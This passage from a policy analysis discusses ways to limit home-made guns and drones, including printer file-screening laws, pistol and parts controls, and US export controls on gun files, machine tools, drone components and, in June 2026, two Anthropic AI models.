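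Manufacturers also worry about cost. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) says a printer would need either enough computing power to check files itself or a connection to an online service. Small companies might not be able to afford the extra computing power, and an online service could lead to a charge for each print. Open-source printers, whose designs anyone can copy and change, may have no company to add the software. Columbia's detectors ran on a laptop in about a tenth of a second per file, which suggests the computing cost could be small. Developing, certifying and updating the software would cost more than running it, and a free detector from the state or a university would help small firms most.

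Hobbyists make a simpler argument about responsibility. An open-source advocate quoted in Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* points out that nobody requires table saws to scan wood for weapon shapes. The usual answer is that colour copiers already refuse to copy banknotes. EFF replies that a banknote has one specific design, while guns can take unlimited forms. Conversion devices for a single brand of pistol vary more than banknotes but less than guns, so the comparison supports a narrow mandate better than a broad one.

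EFF's other concerns are privacy, speech and competition. If printers send every job to an online service, companies and artists lose control over unpublished designs. Once the system exists, a government could add other forbidden objects, and a large manufacturer could use it to lock customers into its own software. EFF made these arguments in April 2026 against a harsher draft of the law, which made sharing gun files a felony and required people to buy printers in person. The final law makes sharing a misdemeanour and drops the in-person requirement. In July, after the law had passed, *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) still urged other states not to copy it.

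A detector that runs on the user's own computer would answer much of the privacy objection, because the design would not have to be sent to anyone else. New York's law allows this but does not require it, so privacy will depend heavily on the working group's choice. Local checking would do less to stop later governments from adding to the list of banned shapes. Only a legal limit on what the software may look for would address that.

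The NRA regards home gunmaking as an American tradition that the Constitution protects. Its spokesman John Commerford told Lieb that such measures restrict only responsible people who follow the law. That criticism partly applies to Colorado's ban, which relies on people obeying it or getting caught. Printer blocking is meant to affect people who would ignore a ban, including those who don't know how to get around the software. No one knows how many of them there are, and each side tends to assume a number that supports its position.

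### Controlling physical inputs

Another approach is to control what a maker has to buy, as Veillon proposes for primers and propellants. Primers are easier to control than files because they can't be sent electronically and dealers can recognise them without software. The control also works the same way whether a person or an AI system designed the gun.

This approach would probably work best in countries that already restrict ammunition. It would do little in most of the United States, where cartridges are easy to buy and many people load their own as a hobby. Stricter rules would mainly affect hunters and sport shooters, who would far outnumber offenders, just as harmless prints outnumber gun parts.

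The most important thing people buy to use a conversion device is the pistol itself. In October 2025, California's governor signed a law that prohibits the sale of certain easily converted semi-automatic pistols (Office of Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel, *Governor Newsom Signs First-In-The-Nation Legislation to Close DIY Machine Gun Loophole*, 2025). From 31 May 2027, New York will make it a felony for dealers to sell "convertible" pistols. If manufacturers redesign their pistols in response, conversion devices that fit the old ones may not work on the new ones, however many people have the files for printing them.

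NRA-ILA (2026) objects that New York's ban covers commonly owned handguns even if nobody has fitted them with a conversion device. The ban does burden lawful buyers, and older pistols will last for decades. But it requires a few manufacturers to change a product they control, while a printer mandate relies on software to screen millions of unrelated objects. For conversion devices, changing the pistol seems more dependable, and AI-generated variants of the device would undermine it less.

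Long Island Business reports that California also treats unfinished frames, receivers and similar parts much like finished guns, requiring background checks, serial numbers and sales through licensed dealers. Such controls are less effective against printing than against kits, because people can print the regulated part at home. But a maker who prints only the frame still has to buy the other parts, and most US states do not require a background check for those. A legislature that wanted to slow home gunmaking without inspecting anyone's files could start by requiring one.

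## Export controls on gun files, machines and AI models

State laws on printers and files apply only within one state. Export controls require a licence before goods, software or technical information go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The US government has used them against printed-gun files since 2013, and in June 2026 it used them to restrict two AI models.

### How information becomes an export

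Two American agencies issue most of these licences. The State Department handles weapons and the technical data for making them, which it lists on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department handles goods and information with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. Emailing a controlled drawing to a colleague in Berlin counts as an export.

An export can also happen inside the United States. If a Texas company shows controlled technology to a visiting Canadian engineer, US officials treat that as an export to Canada. The legal term is "deemed export", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The rule does not apply if the person shown the technology is a US citizen or lawful permanent resident.

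Websites make this harder because a page that Americans can read is usually open to everyone else too. If posting a file counts as exporting it, anyone who needs a licence to export the file also needs one to publish it online. The Commerce rules avoid most of this problem by excluding information that is already public, so nobody needs a licence to put a gunsmithing textbook online. However, certain gun files can need a licence even when they are freely available.

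### The Defense Distributed dispute

Defense Distributed, Cody Wilson's organisation, published the Liberator and other gun files in 2013. The State Department promptly told it to take them down, and later decided that some of the files broke arms export rules, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). The group sued in 2015. In 2016, a federal appeals court refused to let it publish while the case continued, because the judges thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the harm to the group.

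In 2018 the Trump administration settled with Defense Distributed and agreed to let the group publish. The group later alleged that the government had broken the terms of the settlement, according to a court opinion reprinted in its *Appendix Volume 2 of 2* (2026).

Several states objected immediately. Washington's attorney general sued in July 2018, and a federal judge eventually ruled that the administration had broken federal law by trying to allow the files online (Washington State Office of the Attorney General, *Court agrees with AG Ferguson*). New Jersey's attorney general also threatened legal action. Defense Distributed took the files off its website by the end of July, but from August to November it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

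In January 2020 the State and Commerce Departments issued linked rules that transferred export control of most ordinary guns, and of the information for making them, from State to Commerce. About 20 states sued again, and on 6 March a judge blocked the part that covered printed-gun files (International Trade Insights, *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms*, 2021). The rest took effect on 9 March.

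An appeals court overturned that decision on 27 April 2021, and the files came under Commerce's rules on 26 May. The judges held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing this kind of transfer. They did not rule on whether the transfer was wise or whether gun files are speech.

### The rule in force

The current rule requires a Commerce licence before anyone posts certain gun files on the internet. According to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), the rule covers any file that software can turn into machine instructions for a complete gun, frame or receiver "with no or minimal additional information or manipulation from the operator(s)". Anyone unsure whether a file qualifies can ask Commerce for an official classification.

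The rule doesn't cover files for many other gun parts. Conversion devices are handled separately because the 2020 changes left such parts on the State Department's list. The rule applies only to exports, so it doesn't stop one American from giving a file to another.

Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key* quotes the states' argument that moving the files to Commerce "would effectively deregulate" them. This overstates the legal change, since the most important files still need a licence, but it is closer to the truth about what people can find. The Lausanne researchers found 2,133 entries over a 28-month period. The Commerce rule applied for about 23 of those months, and the State Department's stricter rules applied for the other five. There might have been more entries without any controls, but neither set of rules kept the designs off the open web.

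The rule has had a clearer effect on publishers that can be identified and located. Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020, but it screens visitors and excludes people outside the United States. An anonymous designer or a site in another country has much less reason to restrict access.

AI could also change which files the rule covers. The test depends on how much work the operator has to do, and AI agents can now do some of the work of preparing a model for a machine. If Commerce counts that as work by software, a file that once took a skilled person to prepare could start to require a licence, even if the file itself hasn't changed. The 2021 notice predates such agents and doesn't cover this case.

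### The free-speech argument and the reply

Defense Distributed argues that requiring a licence to post gun files amounts to requiring a licence to speak. It says a CAD file conveys technical and political ideas and does nothing until a person chooses to load it into a machine. In the first lawsuit, the State Department answered that it was regulating the export of a means of making weapons, not the ideas in the files.

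Both sides can draw on older cases about computer code. In the 1990s the US government required licences to export encryption software, and two professors who wanted to publish their code challenged the requirement. One appeals court ruled in 1999 that cryptographers used such code to express ideas, though it later withdrew the opinion. Another went further in 2000, comparing code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. In 2001 a third court upheld a ban on software that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the code did.

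The latest ruling on whether code is speech concerns a New Jersey law rather than an export control. The law makes it a crime to give printable gun files to people in the state who aren't licensed manufacturers. Writing for a federal appeals court in February, Krause (2026) said in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that code is not automatically speech. Whether it counts as speech depends on what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how people use it, and what it expresses. Krause rejected a comparison between code and sheet music because a score has no purely practical use. She added that robbing a bank isn't speech, even though it may be the best way to teach someone how to do it.

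The court never decided whether gun files pass this test. Defense Distributed had listed file types without explaining what each contained or how people used it, and had turned down a chance to add the details. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article in a Richmond law journal, calls the decision "A New Test and a New Obstacle".

In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" (*Petition and Appendix Volume 1 of 2*, 2026). In September the court told New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards's *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026). The court could still decline to hear the case.

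Even if courts treat gun files as speech, they might still allow the government to restrict them. The court in the DVD case accepted that code could be speech and still upheld the ban. But the federal rule requires permission before publication, and American courts are especially suspicious of such requirements because officials can use them to suppress speech before anyone hears it. The free-speech case is probably strongest for drawings and explanations that people read to learn how a gun works, and weakest for files that are ready to run on a machine.

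### Machine tools and metal printers

Controls on machines avoid the speech problem. The main international list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 countries that began in 1996. Its members agree on which goods with military uses need an export licence, and each applies the list through its own laws. The United States, Russia and most of Europe belong to it, but China does not.

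Whether the list covers a machine tool depends mainly on its precision and on how many axes of movement it can coordinate at once. A machine that can tilt and turn a part while cutting it to within a few thousandths of a millimetre can make turbine blades or missile components. A typical desktop mill moves along three axes and is much less precise, so it falls below the thresholds.

The thresholds are meant for work such as making jet engines, which takes far more accuracy than making an ordinary gun. Factories made reliable guns long before computer-controlled machines existed. Lowering the threshold enough to cover gunmaking would mean requiring export licences for the kind of machines found in school workshops.

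For years the list did not cover metal printers. Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so Russia can block additions, and the United States and several allies have begun to adopt matching controls outside the arrangement. In September 2024 the Commerce Department added controls on metal printers that use a laser, electron beam or electric arc in a controlled atmosphere and can monitor a part and correct the process as they build it. These are industrial machines, and the control does not cover home printers, which work in plastic.

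American export rules would have little effect on home 3D printers, since China makes most of them. A Chinese printer sold to a buyer in Ohio is an import, and US export controls don't apply to imports or to sales between Americans.

Even when goods fall below the technical thresholds, governments can still block their sale to particular countries and users. Western countries have done this to Russia on a very large scale since 2022, and their bans cover many ordinary industrial goods. Such bans work against a country when officials can track its trade, but they are much harder to apply to an individual buyer.

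### Drone parts

Controls on drones also start with performance. The Wassenaar list covers drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for a minimum length of time, and a separate agreement on missile technology covers much larger, long-range aircraft. Some rules for particular countries cover ordinary components as well. In February 2023 the United States published a list of components that investigators had found in Iranian drones, and began requiring licences to send them to Iran regardless of their performance.

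China's export rules matter most for small drones because so many of the parts come from there. In September 2023 China began requiring export licences for certain engines, infrared cameras, radars and radio equipment, and temporarily for some consumer drones with advanced features. A year later it dropped the temporary control and banned exports of any civilian drone that the seller knows, or should know, is for terrorism or military use.

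That ban formally covers a cheap quadcopter, but whether it applies depends on what the seller knows. An order from someone plotting an attack looks much the same to a shop as a farmer's order for the same model. Many small buyers never deal with an exporter because they buy from a local shop whose stock has already crossed the border.

Export controls on drone motors would limit an army much more than a small cell. Suppose an army builds 10,000 four-rotor drones a month, which takes 40,000 motors. If new controls cut its motor supply by 90%, it can build only 1,000 drones a month. A cell that wants one drone needs only four motors, which it can probably find in a hobby shop or take from a used aircraft.

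Large, legitimate manufacturers can be easier to cut off from parts than small buyers, because they order thousands of identical parts under their own names. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, an American drone company. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone.

Export controls have had mixed results even against a state. Russia put an Nvidia Jetson module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, although Western governments had been restricting such electronics for years. The controls may still have made the modules take longer to get and cost more.

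### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign nationals it employed in the United States. The reported concern was the models' ability to find weaknesses in software. Nothing in the public accounts of the order concerns weapons or fabrication.

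The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Commerce relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets it impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

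The letter applied to foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers. It had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. Other companies had built the models into their own software, so a foreign employee might be using one without logging in to Anthropic's service.

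The restrictions came off in stages:

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 12 June | Commerce issued the order, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone |
| 23 June | A customer with employees in Canada sued the government |
| 26 June | Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models |
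| 1 July | Anthropic restored access |

The Commerce Secretary told Anthropic in a final letter that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had strengthened its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that officials had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This request was not an export order, but it also kept a leading model from the public for a time.

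### Is using a model an export?

The legal case for the order was weak in places. When someone uses Fable 5 online, the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls, and the user never sees its parameters. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

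The government could reply that a foreign company can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a concern Anthropic has raised about Chinese competitors. But *Harvard Law Review* notes that the rules on deemed exports leave out finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a program to its source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing the program an export of the code, the possibility of copying a model may not make using it an export either.

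The military-intelligence power also fit the order poorly, since it concerns users linked to a short list of countries and the order covered every foreigner. The customer sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority, but the government withdrew the order a week later, which left the main questions open.

A different theory would fit weapons better. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to make a controlled item. Commerce did not rely on this theory in June. It would struggle to show which controlled items an answer about software helps to make, but a printable file for a gun frame is already on the list of things that need a licence. If an AI service generated such a file for a customer abroad, Commerce could make the simpler argument that the file itself, rather than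 the whole model, was an export.

The June order is a precedent mainly for how quickly officials can act. They spent years in court over gun files that remained available throughout, but they removed two AI models from the market in an evening because one company controlled the only authorised way to use them. The same method would not work on an open-weight model once people had copies.

Because the order was imposed so quickly, it also cut off every user, including defenders, researchers and ordinary customers, over abilities that Anthropic said other public models shared. That objection would be stronger against a similar order over gun design, because people could often replace the model with a free file that hobbyists have already tested. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who noted that earlier attempts to restrict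 software exports, such as the encryption controls of the 1990s, had generally failed. But people could copy and share encryption code, so it is a better comparison for gun files and open-weight models than for a model that stays on its developer's computers.

### Small models that the controls miss

In January 2026, before the order, Gupta and Reddie (2026), two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had argued in *The LLM Mirage* that the United States was watching the wrong AI systems. They criticise the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. A 2023 executive order had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and export rules restricted the most powerful chips. Gupta and Reddie think such rules can look strict while missing small systems built for one military task.

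One example is Ukraine's use of AI models with only millions of parameters, roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. The models run on Jetson modules, which are about 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips. Another example is Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset made for training software to find radars and missile equipment on American and allied warships.

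A rough calculation shows how far below the threshold such systems are. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each piece of data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of data. For a hypothetical model with 10 million parameters and 10 billion pieces of data, C is about 6 × 10¹⁷, or less than one hundred-millionth of the threshold. Image-recognition models need more calculations per parameter than this rule implies, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, C would still be less than one hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

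The examples show that useful military AI can be small, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm the current controls allow. The United States has armed Ukraine, so Ukrainian drones aren't a failure of American export policy, and a dataset of warships doesn't show that anyone has built a working weapon. Compute thresholds may also be reasonable for the dangers they were designed for, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, if those dangers depend on the most capable general models.

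Gupta and Reddie's Berkeley proposal would define AI weaponization by what people intend and what a system can do, and would update the rules through regular tests. This would cover small targeting systems that fall below a compute threshold. It would also be much harder to enforce, because officials can count chips in a shipment but can't easily find a small program on a laptop. The proposal could improve decisions about what to control, but it wouldn't make it easier to stop the software from spreading.

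Large and small models can also work together. Restricting access to a large model might prevent someone from writing a program like those on Drone-Bench, but it would not stop them from using a program that others had already shared.

### Whom the controls could slow

Because export controls depend on borders, they affect these buyers and users very differently:

| Control | A lone maker | An armed group | A state |
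| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence to post gun files | Very little, because copies are widespread | Very little | Not relevant to a state with arms factories |
| Limits on precise machine tools and metal printers | None for ordinary printed guns | Little, unless it wants demanding metal parts | Some delay for engines, missiles and similar equipment |
| Controls on drone parts | Little for hobby drones | Some cost and delay for better cameras, engines and large orders | Some, especially where supply is concentrated |
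| Limits on access to a leading AI model | Potentially quick, but a rule about foreigners exempts citizens | Some, until members find another model | Least for states with capable models of their own |
| Compute and chip thresholds | None | None for small, specialised models | Could slow the training of large models |

Export controls are mostly unsuited to stopping a lone weapon maker in the United States, and safeguards that apply to every user would work better. Livelsberger and Mangione were American citizens, so the June order, applied as written, would have left both free to use the restricted models. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users. If companies learn to check nationality reliably, a future order would have less effect on domestic attackers.

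Export controls are better suited to foreign armed groups. A restriction that applied only to foreigners would have covered Boko Haram's paid AI subscriptions. But the group had already shown that it could replace lost accounts, and it could have switched to a less capable model that still met its needs. Restrictions on drone parts might do more, particularly against a group trying to expand from a few aircraft to a regular supply, because its orders would become large enough for suppliers to notice and shortages would begin to matter.

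Controls on machines and chips affect states most, because states want the demanding parts and large quantities that the thresholds were written for. A person copying a plastic gun part at home doesn't need anything on the control lists. States can also use intelligence services and front companies to get around the controls, and their industries can develop substitutes. The controls are therefore likely to delay states and raise their costs, which can matter a great deal during a war.
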